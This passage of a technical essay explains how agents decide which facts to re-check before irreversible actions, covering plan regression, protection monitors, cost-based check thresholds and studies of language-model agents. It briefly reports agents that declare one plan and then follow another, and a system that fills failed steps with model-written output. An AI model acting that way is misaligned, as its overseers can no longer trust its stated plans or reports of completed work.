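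Plan monitoring can also prevent the irreversible step. If, before the transfer, A writes that the parts are out of stock, the preconditions of the payment still hold, so an agent that checks only those will pay. An agent that checks the whole plan will notice that reaching the goal requires A to have the parts.

Neither method helps if the firm's own customer has withdrawn the order that the parts were for, because every fact in the table may still hold even though the firm no longer needs the parts. Fritz criticises earlier monitoring systems for missing changes in goals, which do happen in realistic settings. To catch them, the agent has to check the reason for the goal, here the customer's order, or ask the user. The agent could then still ask A for a refund before the parts ship.

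### Working backwards from the goal

A kernel is the result of a general procedure called regression, as Fritz observes, although the 1972 paper does not describe it that way. Regression starts with the facts that should hold at the end and works backwards through the remaining actions to find the facts that must hold now. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, write one step of it as

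R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a)

Here ψ is the set of facts that must hold after action a. The agent removes the facts that a adds, because a will supply them, and includes the preconditions of a. The rule fails if a deletes anything in ψ, since the action would then destroy something that the plan needs. (The definition also requires everything that a adds to be in ψ, which is true throughout this example.)

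After the payment, the calculation for the supplier plan goes as follows.

1. The goal is that A has the money, A has the parts, the standby order is cancelled and the payment is in the accounts.
2. The last action is the entry. It supplies "payment in the accounts", so that fact comes off the list. It needs the accounts to be open for entries, which goes on the list, and A to have the money, which is already there.
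3. The action before that is the cancellation. It supplies "standby order cancelled", which comes off the list, and needs the standby order to be open, which goes on.
4. No actions remain between this point and the present. The agent must therefore check that A has the money, A has the parts, the standby order is open and the accounts are open for entries.

This is the same list as the kernel in the triangle table. The agent can check it with about four queries, one each to the bank, A, B and the accounting system. It doesn't need to check the invoice or the firm's balance again, because nothing left in the plan depends on them. It can also ignore everything that was never in the table. Fikes and colleagues needed about 160 statements to describe a typical state of Shakey's seven rooms, but a kernel contains only those that the remaining steps rely on. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring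 Plan Optimality During Execution*, also conclude that an agent with limited sensing can use such a list to decide what to look at and what to ignore.

The calculation above doesn't use the description of the payment, because regression runs only through actions the agent has yet to take. The list of facts to check is therefore the same whether or not the payment tool is reliable. "A has the money" is on the list because the rest of the plan needs it to be true, and the agent looks to find out whether the payment made it true.

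However, regression cannot produce a fact that is missing from both the goal and the preconditions. If the user had described the goal only as "cancel the standby order and enter the payment", A's stock would not be on the list.

A correct list also doesn't help if the agent checks it against old information. PLANEX tested its kernels against a stored model of the world, which the robot updated as it went. In Fikes's scenario, the model wrongly showed a door as open, so the test passed, and the robot discovered the mistake only when it reached the door. A language-model agent would make the same mistake if it worked out the four facts and then looked for them in its context instead of querying the bank.

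The agent may not need all four readings. Fritz reports that Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi proposed four criteria in 1986 for choosing what to check: how uncertain a fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the agent could recover if it turned out to be false. Regression covers only dependence. Ease of recovery also matters: the agent has little reason to check whether the accounts are closed before cancelling, because if they are, it can enter the payment later. Boutilier's *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* weighs the value of each check against its cost.

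### Facts that must stay true

An agent that checks only before and after its actions may not discover a problem until days after it arose. Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, consider an action that succeeds and a second action that needs its result several days later. If something destroys that result in between, the agent won't find out until it checks the second action's preconditions.

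Their remedy is to monitor the fact for as long as the plan relies on it. For every dependency in the plan, the planner sends the execution system a record of the fact, its expected value, the step that needs it and the step or steps that supply it. The execution system turns each record into a protection monitor. When new information about the fact arrives, the monitor compares it with the expected value. It ignores a mismatch if a step that should supply the fact has not run yet. Otherwise, the system can take another action to restore the fact, request a repair from the planner, or abandon the plan if there is no time for either.

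Suppose the agent pays A on Monday, the bank returns the money on Tuesday, and the cancellation is due on Thursday. A check on Thursday is early enough to save the standby order, but the firm has lost two days. With continuous monitoring, the agent would learn of the problem on Tuesday and have more time to pay again before A sells the parts to someone else. Reece and Tate suggest that a system with permission to carry out only part of a plan could similarly use monitoring to protect the results of the early steps while it waits for approval of the rest. This would suit a firm whose manager has to sign off the cancellation.

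Protection monitors react to changes in the system's model of the world and do not observe the world themselves. Reece and Tate acknowledge that the monitors are only as good as the system's sensing. A language-model agent that is idle from Monday to Thursday receives no new information during that time. For the monitor to work, the harness would have to receive notices of returned payments from the bank or query the account at intervals.

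### Plans that allow more than one order

A monitor tied to one sequence of steps can raise a false alarm. In the supplier plan, the agent has to pay first but can then do the cancellation and the entry in either order. Suppose it plans to cancel first, but the bookkeeper has already entered the payment and closed the accounts for the month, so only the cancellation remains. A monitor built for the original sequence still checks that the accounts are open, because that sequence has an entry after the cancellation. None of its kernels holds, so it triggers replanning. A monitor that also allowed the other order would detect that the agent only has to cancel.

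Muise and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. Their method regresses the goal through all the permitted orders, sharing the work where the orders overlap, and compiles the resulting conditions into a decision diagram. Given the current state, a single pass through the diagram returns the next action on the shortest route to the goal that the plan still allows.

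They tested the method on five domains from the International Planning Competition and reported that it was 2 to 17 times faster and up to 2.5 times more robust than standard monitoring of a sequential plan. The speed comes from the diagram, not from flexible ordering. When they built a diagram for a plan with only one order and tested it on 500 random states per problem, it was six times faster on average than checking the same conditions one at a time. The time saved was sometimes only milliseconds, which could matter to a robot playing football but not to an agent that calls a language model for every decision.

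The robustness figure compares the number of states in which each monitor could still return an action. The flexible monitor covered between 1 and 2.5 times as many states as the sequential one, so it had no advantage on some problems. The count includes states that could never occur.

The gains were larger in domains the researchers designed with few ordering constraints. When all the actions were independent, the advantage in coverage grew exponentially with the number of actions, but so did the number of conditions, which became unwieldy beyond about 15 actions. In another domain, a simulator made a randomly chosen fact false at every step. Over 1,000 trials, the flexible monitor always reached the goal, while the sequential monitor's chance of success fell towards zero as plans grew longer. These results show what flexible monitoring can achieve in favourable domains, and the competition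 problems are a better guide to tightly ordered plans. The supplier plan is between the two, because its irreversible payment has to come first but the order of the other steps can vary.

### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can still work after a better one has become available. Fritz and McIlraith extended regression to cover this case. Their planner keeps the alternatives it rejected, along with their costs. It regresses the cost of the chosen plan and of each alternative to find which facts in the current state affect the comparison. When one of these facts changes, the monitor recalculates only the costs that depend on it and triggers replanning if an alternative now appears to have a lower cost.

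In one example, an agent has to buy goods at either a nearby market or a more distant one with lower prices. If the agent needs more goods than it expected, the lower prices may outweigh the longer drive, even though the original plan would still succeed. The monitor ignores price changes at markets that were never under consideration, because they make no difference.

The researchers tested the method on 2,574 cases from a shopping domain of this kind, changing one fact in each. In 1,785 cases, the monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best. In 105, the plan no longer worked. In the other 684, the monitor could not rule out a better plan, and a full search showed that the original was still the best in 340 of them. In the remaining 344, the plan worked but a better one existed, which a monitor that checked only whether the plan still worked would have missed. The researchers chose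 the changes systematically, so these proportions don't indicate how often real plans become outdated. On average, the method was about 209 times faster than planning again from scratch, partly because a change affected only 1.18% of the preconditions that a new search would have evaluated.

An irreversible step changes which comparisons are worth making. If B halves its price before the agent pays A, the firm may do better to buy from B, so the agent should check B's price before it sends the transfer. Once A has the money, B's price matters only if A would give a refund. After paying, the agent can drop most facts about alternatives from its list and concentrate on whether the remaining steps will work.

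### Applying this to language-model agents

Regression needs a list of each action's preconditions and effects, which language-model agents seldom have. Their plans are usually in ordinary prose. Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that standard tool schemas describe how to call a tool, but not when the call is appropriate or what it changes.

Researchers tested whether language models could infer the preconditions and effects of 100 invented tools, including ones for calendars, email and files. The models were given different kinds of evidence, such as a tool's name, its documentation, or traces of the state before and after a call. From documentation, the models identified preconditions almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 1.00 (a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions), but they scored only 0.77 on effects. For example, several models inferred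 that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next step needed the identifier of a specific event.

Babu and Iyer then used the inferred lists to hide every tool except the one the agent needed next. Lists that Claude Opus 4.8 derived from documentation revealed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 decision points, and at 100% with traces. Four models then attempted 102 tasks and succeeded 98.0% of the time with lists derived from both documentation and traces, 99.0% with handwritten lists, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

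These results suggest that models can draft usable lists, at least for simple tools. But the traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, so they probably contained the facts those tasks needed. The tool calls were simulated and had no irreversible effects. The lists also have no equivalent of the deletions in STRIPS, so they cannot show that one step destroys what another needs. The experiment used the lists to choose tools, not to check whether earlier steps had worked.

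Mistakes in the listed effects would affect monitoring. If the list wrongly includes a fact among a later step's effects, regression removes that fact from the agent's checks, and the agent may miss a problem. If the list omits a real effect, the agent will require a fact that the plan was going to supply anyway and raise a false alarm.

In *RunAgent* (2026), a language model reads the task and derives constraints that must hold for a prose plan to be carried out correctly. The system then works through the plan step by step, and if a step keeps failing, it falls back on a response written by a language model so that the plan can finish. That may be reasonable for a calculation, but it would be dangerous for a failed transfer, because the response would not put the money in A's account and the later steps would go ahead as if it were there.

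Even a good list of facts to check can be for a plan the agent isn't following. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines agents that declare one plan and then deviate from it. In one common design, a planner writes the plan and passes it to an executor, but nothing forces the executor to follow it. Regression through the declared plan would then yield the facts needed for steps the agent may never take, and the agent would have to redo the list whenever its intentions change.

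Some test environments avoid these difficulties by supplying the information. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents can look up descriptions of the available actions and read the current state, and are told to do so when unsure of a fact. A single action with an unmet precondition ends the run. Business software is less strict about the conditions that matter here. B's website will accept the cancellation whether or not A has the money, so the agent gets no error to learn from.

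Every kind of planner is also limited by what John McCarthy in 1977 called the qualification problem. Nobody can state all the conditions an action needs in order to have its intended effects. In the previous section, Gemini CLI moved Gupta's files into a folder that did not exist. The need for the folder was obvious, and regression from the file moves would have produced that condition at once. In the PocketOS case, the agent needed to check that the storage volume held no live data. The deletion would work either way, so that condition would have been on the list of things to check only if a person or the model had thought to include it.

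## When a check is worth its cost

Working backwards from the goal gave the purchasing agent four facts to check before it cancels the standby order. Checking them might take a few seconds or mean waiting a day for the bank, so the agent needs a way to weigh the benefit of a check against the time it takes.

### A rule for one check

Suppose the agent believes that A has the money and is about to take a follow-on action that relies on this. Six numbers matter:

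- p is the chance that the belief is wrong.
- L is the loss that the follow-on action would then add.
- c is the cost of looking.
- d is the chance that a look finds the fault if there is one.
- f is the false alarm rate, the chance that a look shows a fault when there is none.
- k is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends investigating it.

If the agent goes ahead without looking, its expected loss is pL. If it looks first and holds the action whenever it sees a fault, its expected loss is

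c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fk

The terms are the cost of the look, the loss from faults that the look misses, and the cost of false alarms. Looking is better when this sum is smaller than pL, which rearranges to

p > (c + fk) / (dL + fk)

The derivation assumes that a fault found in time costs nothing further. If B charges a fee to keep the standby order open while the firm sorts out the payment, the check saves only L minus the fee, and that amount should replace L in the formula.

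In the payment example, suppose a check costs $2, finds 95% of faults and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, and each false alarm costs $30. Cancelling the standby order when A has not been paid would cost the firm $10,000. The agent should then check if the probability that the payment failed is above (2 + 0.6) / (9,500 + 0.6), which is about 0.03%, or one in 3,700.

The note in the accounts is different because a bookkeeper can correct it. If a wrong note costs $20 to correct, the threshold is (2 + 0.6) / (19 + 0.6), or about 13%. With a 1% chance that the payment failed, checking before the cancellation cuts the expected loss from $100 to about $7.60, but checking before the note raises it from 20 cents to about $2.60.

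The agent rarely knows p, but it hardly needs to for the cancellation. The threshold would still be about 0.05% if the check found only half of all faults, and about 0.2% if the check cost ten times as much. The agent can skip the check only if it has strong reason to trust the payment, such as a bank's guarantee that "completed" means the money has arrived. The decision about the note depends much more on the estimate of p, and language models are not reliable at this kind of weighing. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that agents failed to balance exploration against its cost optimally even in simple settings.

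### Why the next action matters more than the last one

The formula does not include the size of the payment, because looking cannot undo a step the agent has already taken. The value of a look depends on what comes next. If a $50,000 transfer is the last step of the plan and nobody can do anything about it, L is zero and the look is not worth $2.

Doing nothing can also be a follow-on action. If the bank can recall a misdirected transfer within an hour, an agent that moves on without checking gives up that chance, and L is the amount it could have recovered. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions raises L in the same way.

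*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point about facts that an agent remembers from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent can use a shipping address the user gave it sixty days ago to send routine printed documents without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address has the same age, source and recorded confidence in both cases, so the agent could not decide when to check using a score based on the memory alone.

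An irreversible step can still make later checks more valuable, because it can raise L by removing a fallback. Suppose the agent's next task is to promise the firm's customer a delivery date. While the standby order is open, a wrong belief about A's stock does little harm, since the firm can buy from B and still deliver on time. Once the agent has cancelled that order, the firm could lose the customer over the same wrong belief. The agent then has more reason to ask A whether the parts are ready, even though the chance of error is no higher.

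### When to stop without looking

The agent can also hold the cancellation without looking at the bank account, for example by passing the matter to a person. Doctors face a similar choice between sending a patient home, testing, and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the testing threshold, test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold.

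*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives both thresholds for a test that costs nothing. The testing threshold has the same form as the rule above with c = 0. The disease corresponds to the fault, and treatment to holding the action. Here d is the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and f is the share of healthy patients it wrongly identifies as ill.

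The upper threshold comes from comparing a look with holding the action straight away. Holding costs k if nothing was wrong, and under the earlier assumption it costs nothing if there was a fault. Looking is then the better choice as long as

p < ((1 − f)k − c) / ((1 − d)L + (1 − f)k)

| | Cancelling the standby order | Note in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the payment failed (L) | $10,000 | $20 |
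| Go ahead without looking if p is below | 0.03% | 13% |
| Hold the action without looking if p is above | 5.2% | 90% |
| The most that a look could be worth | $28 | $11 |

The upper threshold for the cancellation is low because the check misses one fault in twenty. If the chance of a failed payment is 10%, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 0.6% that the payment failed. The expected loss would then be about $56 from cancelling and about $30 from holding, so the agent should hold the cancellation or find a better source, such as confirmation from A that the money has arrived. If the check never missed a fault, the upper threshold would rise to about 93%.

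As a check costs more, the two thresholds move closer together until they meet. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, call the cost at which they meet the maximal test cost. They studied patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso, where malaria caused about 25% of rainy-season fevers in those aged five and over. Without costs, that 25% fell between the thresholds of 3% and 60.9%, so a nurse should test. But once the researchers included the cost of the drugs and put a monetary value on averted deaths, the maximal test cost was €0.64, so the test, at €0.71, was not worthwhile.

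In the payment example, the maximum is (d − f)kL / (k + L), which gives the bottom row of the table. A look before the cancellation is never worth more than $27.90, however large L becomes, because the agent can always hold the action for $30. A firm therefore has less use for expensive checks if its agents can pause and ask someone cheaply.

Wang and colleagues hold the chance of error fixed and vary the loss. They prove that, as the loss grows, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking and then to declining without a check. Their model treats declining as equally costly whether or not there was a fault. With a 1% chance of error, a $2 check that is right 95% of the time and a $30 cost of declining, their formulas give the following results:

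- Below about $190, the check is worthless even if it is free. After a bad reading the chance of a fault is still only 16%, so the agent should go ahead anyway.
- Between about $190 and $400, a bad reading would change the decision, but not often enough to justify $2.
- Between about $400 and $52,000, the agent should check.
- Above about $52,000, the agent should decline without checking, because even a good reading would not make the action safe enough.

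Checking more as the stakes rise therefore works only up to a point, unless the check is perfect. If a perfect check costs less than $29.70, the agent should check however high the stakes are.

They also point out that a check is valuable only when its result changes what the agent does, so it is a mistake to score checks by how much they lower the expected loss of the planned action. If the agent will cancel the order regardless, good readings lower its estimate of the loss and bad readings raise it, and these changes average out to zero. After subtracting the cost of checking, the score is never positive, so an agent that relied on it would never check.

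Scoring checks one at a time, even correctly, can undervalue checks that work together. The bank's records might show that the money left, and A's might show that it arrived, but neither record alone might justify the cancellation. An agent that considers one check at a time will then make neither. In one configuration, when Wang and colleagues let their system consider pairs of checks, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100%. It allowed no harmful actions in either case, but the average cost of checking rose about twentyfold.

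### Choosing what to check over a whole plan

In a plan with many steps, the agent has to decide which facts to check at each point. Boutilier worked out a model of this problem in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2000). The motivating example is a driver whose best route runs through a junction and then along a road that may be blocked. If the driver learns at the junction that the road is blocked, the best detour has a certain value. If the driver finds out only on reaching the blockage, the best remaining route is worth less. The expected value of checking at the junction is

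P(blocked) × (value of the detour − value after getting stuck)

The check is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost. For a perfect check, where d = 1 and f = 0, the condition reduces to the earlier rule, p > c/L.

Checking before setting out could be better still, because the driver has more routes to choose from. But the road might become blocked later, or a traffic jam might clear before the driver arrives. If the detour from the junction is nearly as good as the best alternative from home, the driver can wait and check at the junction.

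To handle these choices together, Boutilier divides every step of the plan into stages:

1. The agent chooses which of the remaining preconditions to check, pays for the checks and updates its probabilities.
2. It either continues with the next action or abandons the plan for the best alternative available at that point.
3. If it continues, outside events may make any precondition false, or true again, before the next step.

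The agent needs to know how likely each precondition is to fail, how accurate and costly each check is, what the best alternative would be worth at each point, and what would happen if it tried an action whose precondition had failed. With those numbers, the problem can be written as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when the agent cannot see the full state of the world and must rely on probabilities. A solver starts from the last decision and works backwards to find the best choice for every set of probabilities the agent might hold.

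The problem is hard because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of preconditions. Ten preconditions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. The agent can choose from up to 1,024 subsets to check, and checking all ten can produce 1,024 sets of readings. On a computer of the time, an exact solution for one three-step plan took 9,608 seconds (about 2.7 hours). Boutilier stopped another three-step run after 21 hours.

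The remedy is to solve a separate problem for each precondition, assuming that no other can fail. In the simpler of two versions, the agent then makes every check included in any of the solutions, and abandons the plan if any solution includes abandoning it. This can make the agent continue too often, because several risks may each be acceptable alone but too large together. The other version corrects for this by working backwards through the plan and replacing the value of success at each step with a lower value that allows for later failures.

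The separate problems for the three-step plan took 5.78 seconds to solve. Boutilier compared the results with the exact solution at 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities. The simpler version lost 4.9% of the achievable value on average and 16.6% at worst, while the corrected one lost 4.7% on average and 14.2% at worst. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, the simpler version always made the best decision. On a five-step plan, the correction improved results by nearly 11% on average where the choice between continuing and abandoning was close. The method could handle a 400-step plan in about four hours. There was no exact solution to compare it with at that length, so the evidence of accuracy comes from one very small problem.

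In that problem, discovering a fault earlier was worth more. The full plan was worth 20. The best alternative was worth 12 before the first step, 8 before the second and 4 before the third, and attempting the third step after its precondition had failed left the agent with 2. Discovering the fault just before the third step therefore gained only 2 points, so even a perfect check at the listed cost of 0.7 would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 35%. Discovering the same fault at the start would have gained 10 points, which lowers the threshold to 7% for an agent that would not check again.

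Boutilier suggests saving effort on long plans by concentrating on critical points, where committing to a step makes the plan very hard to abandon later. In the supplier plan, the payment and the cancellation are both critical points. Before the payment, the firm can still spend its money elsewhere, and before the cancellation it can still buy from B. A check just before either step is the firm's last chance to learn something while it still has that option. The accounting entry removes no options, so the agent can leave it out of the calculation unless someone is about to rely on it.

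Boutilier assumes that preconditions fail independently, which may not suit business tasks. If A goes bankrupt, the agent may lose both the payment and the parts, so a bad answer about one should make it doubt the other. Boutilier expected the model to be fairly easy to extend to such cases. For a language-model agent, it may be harder to obtain the failure rates and the values of the alternatives, which Boutilier assumes somebody can supply or estimate.

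### What looking costs

The $2 in the payment example stands for several costs. Calling the bank's system and having the model process the reply may both cost money, and the call also takes time. If B charges a $200 fee for cancellations after 5 p.m. and the bank won't show the transfer until the next morning, a look costs $202 and the threshold rises from 0.03% to about 2.1%. (Holding the cancellation overnight would incur the same fee.) A bank's records may also lag behind its transfers, which makes an early look less likely to find the fault.

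Agents often work under a step limit, and each check uses a step. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of 15 steps for office tasks on the web and counted a task as failed if the agent exceeded it. An agent that needs 12 steps for the work itself can then make three separate checks, and a fourth would make it fail however useful the information was.

Every reading also makes the model's context longer, which can change how well it works. Enomoto and colleagues measured this on 330 tasks such as ordering items and sorting lists on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. At each step, the agent saw the current web page either as an accessibility tree, which lists mainly the parts that a user can interact with, or as HTML, the page's much longer source code. For GPT-5.1, the input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the tree and 56,653 with the HTML. (Tokens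 are the word fragments that a model processes.)

| Model | Success with the short version | Success with the HTML | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |
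| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |

The stronger models benefited from the extra detail in the HTML, while the weaker ones mostly did worse. With the longer input, gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use page elements that did not exist. GPT-5.1 made fewer mistaken clicks, perhaps because the HTML showed which elements covered others. HTML helped agents filter and sort lists but often hurt when they had to fill in forms.

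This experiment varied the size of each observation, not the number of checks, so it does not show what resources an extra check would take. It does suggest that the agent should request only what it needs. To find out whether A has the money, it can query the status of one transfer instead of loading the whole account page. If it must reread a large page, it may need only the changes. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the shorter page versions from its last nine steps, the input grew to 39,011 tokens. Supplying only the differences between successive pages reduced this to 13,670. Success was 58.8% either way, three percentage points higher than without any history.

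The drawbacks of checking everything can outweigh the benefits. Wang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, running each of 100 tasks once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones. An agent that never checked completed 35.5% of the runs and did something harmful in 19.5%. When a gate verified every action that would change something, the harm rate fell to 8.5%, but the agent completed only 11.0% of the runs and carried out only 55% of the safe actions it proposed. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful actions are (L), which a policy of checking every such action doesn't account for.

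### When looking does harm

If looking were free, it might seem that the agent should always do it. For a lone decision maker this is a theorem, which philosophers call Good's theorem after the statistician I. J. Good. In symbols,

E[ max over a of E(U | a, reading) ] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

Here a is an action and U measures how good the outcome is. The left side is the expected U if the agent looks before choosing an action, and the right side is the expected U if it doesn't.

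The inequality holds because the action the agent would have chosen without looking is still available after every reading, so the best action after each reading is at least as good. Averaging over the readings preserves this. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the reading shows. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies this to an agent whose tools may have become unreliable. Learning whether they have is worth nothing if the agent would verify their output to the same extent either way.

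The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that looking has no cost and does not change the outcomes of the available actions. Information can do harm when these conditions do not hold.

An agent may not have a single probability for each fact. It might be able only to put the chance of a failed payment between 0.01% and 5%, a range that includes the 0.03% threshold. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them. The result depends on how the agent makes a sequence of decisions, and how it should do so is controversial.

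An agent may also be unable to ignore irrelevant text it has read. For example, gpt-oss-20b did much worse when it received the full source of each web page, whereas an ideal reasoner would have ignored the irrelevant parts. Even if a check takes no extra time or money, it can make a weak model's next decision worse.

Other people can react to information, too. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, cites a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that traders can be worse off if someone announces an outcome before they trade. For example, two farmers might agree to share the risk of a bad harvest, but not after both have learned whose harvest failed. An agent's queries can also reveal information. If the agent keeps asking B whether the standby order is still open, B may guess that the firm is thinking of cancelling and offer the parts to another buyer.

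Finally, checking can change what the agent is able to do. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. Zhang tested whether language models notice this kind of consequence by writing 60 short stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Under one rule, reading only gives the agent information, while under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading can block a change it needs to make.

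In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that had to go on its van on Saturday. The troupe forgets the head 70% of the time, but the agent can go back and load it. A photo taken later that day shows whether the head was left behind. Under the second rule, the agent is certain to succeed if it loads the head without looking at the photo and also reads a notice saying where to send the troupe. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the agent sees the head still on its stand and can then no longer load it.

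Five models played 20,520 episodes in total. The table covers the 30 stories in which the agent should leave one record unread.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Success when reading could block changes | Success when reading was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 94% |
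| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 73% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% | 94% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After reading a record that blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change, and when Sonnet did, it nearly always wrote that it would fail. But all three often failed to apply the rule before reading. In the replies that Zhang sampled, Haiku and Sonnet mostly described the harmful record as a way to find out which change to make.

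Telling agents to read less would not be a good remedy, because in other stories the agent had to read some records to succeed. A more specific reminder, that reading can make some changes impossible, worked better. When Zhang added it to the rule, harmful reads fell by about a third for Luna and by half for Haiku and Sonnet. When it appeared under every record, the rates fell to 6%, 3% and 1%, and these models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of episodes. Neither version helped GPT-4o-mini.

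The time-travel stories are artificial, and most queries to a bank or file system do not remove any options. When a query does, Zhang suggests that a warning in that tool's description may work better than a general instruction to the agent. Nobody has yet tested this with the stories, and Zhang notes that another benchmark found no measurable benefit from describing effects in tool documentation. It is safer for a harness designer to provide a query that has no side effects, such as a message preview that does not send a read receipt.

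## How language-model agents choose what to re-check

The rule for a single check works if the agent knows the chance of a fault and the loss it would cause. But an agent in the middle of a task has dozens of beliefs, only rough guesses at both numbers, and a limited number of steps. Some researchers have built methods that choose which belief to check next, while others have let agents choose and recorded what the agents looked at.

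### EnvProbe: a score for every belief

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a method called EnvProbe, which keeps the agent's beliefs in a table with one field per fact. At each step the agent proposes an action, and EnvProbe gives every field four scores between 0 and 1:

- Importance is the field's weight in the task, divided by the largest weight of any field.
- Relevance is how closely the proposed action depends on the field. Direct dependencies score higher than indirect ones.
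- Age is the estimated number of steps since the last check, divided by ten and capped at 1.
- Uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence that the model reports.

EnvProbe adds the four scores for each field. If the highest total reaches a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, the agent reads that field's true value, corrects its belief and plans again. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. Each check uses one step of the task.

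Suppose the purchasing agent has just paid A, received a "success" message and proposed to cancel the standby order. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 2.

| Belief | Importance | Relevance | Age | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the parts | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| The standby order is open | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| A has the money | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
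| The accounts are open for entries | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The agent checks A's stock and then the standby order, and both totals drop below 2. The belief about the money is now two steps older, but its total is only 1.9, so the agent cancels the order without checking with the bank. The success message made that belief look fresh and certain, although the agent still needs to rule out a failed payment. A designer could prevent this by giving a high uncertainty score to every fact that an irreversible step was supposed to change, until a read-back confirms it.

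Song and Cai tested EnvProbe in three simulated environments. One has objects that move and locks that change, another has tools that depend on each other, and the third is a network of routes that open and close. They ran everything on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 far weaker than current agents.

In the tool environment, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at fixed intervals. In the other two environments, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. The importance and relevance scores contributed most to accuracy. In the tool environment, accuracy fell to 27.1% without importance and to 31.0% without relevance.

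Using the model's own uncertainty to choose what to re-check had mixed effects. Removing this factor raised the accuracy of the agent's beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8% but cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute the drop in success to checks taking up steps that the task needed. In the two spatial environments, however, a version that used only importance and relevance did best on both accuracy and task success. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because an agent that checks only what it doubts never discovers the errors it is confident about. In one comparison on spatial tasks, checking by uncertainty alone did no better than checking at fixed intervals (30.3% against 30.7%).

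Two details weaken the evidence for EnvProbe. The only published accuracy for an agent that never checked is 38.7% on spatial tasks, higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%, although the two figures may come from different sets of runs. In the tool environment, where EnvProbe gained most, 0% of its checks corrected a wrong belief, according to the appendix. Song and Cai attribute the 0% to a limitation in how they scored that environment, but the source of the gain remains unclear.

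### Letting the next action decide

EnvProbe's total has no term for what the proposed action would cost if a belief were wrong. Wang and colleagues, who showed that the same remembered address can need a check for one shipment and not for another, built a gate called AMV-Guard around that loss. It works on each proposed action that would change something:

1. A language model and a set of rules list the facts that the action relies on.
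2. A statistical model estimates the chance that each remembered fact is wrong. It uses the memory's age, its source, its agreement with other memories and the agent's stated confidence.
3. The gate works out how much each available check would be worth through its effect on the decision, minus its cost. If no single check is worthwhile, it considers pairs.
4. It makes the best check, updates the probabilities and repeats. When no check is worth making, it lets the action through or declines it. If a reading shows that a required fact is almost certainly false, the agent has to plan again.

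Researchers varied one input at a time to test whether the gate responds to the action. With the same memories, the gate checked the contact and the mobile connection before the agent sent a message, and other facts before it changed a Wi-Fi setting. When only the loss increased, the gate made checks in 0%, 15.8% and 62.8% of cases. At the highest loss, a version that ignored the loss let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases, while the full gate let none through.

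The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for messages, contacts and device settings. In most cases, the researchers changed the world without the agent's knowledge, so two-thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm.

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Runs with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 28.0% | 74.6% |
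| EnvProbe, adapted | 2.02 | 52.2% | 74.5% |
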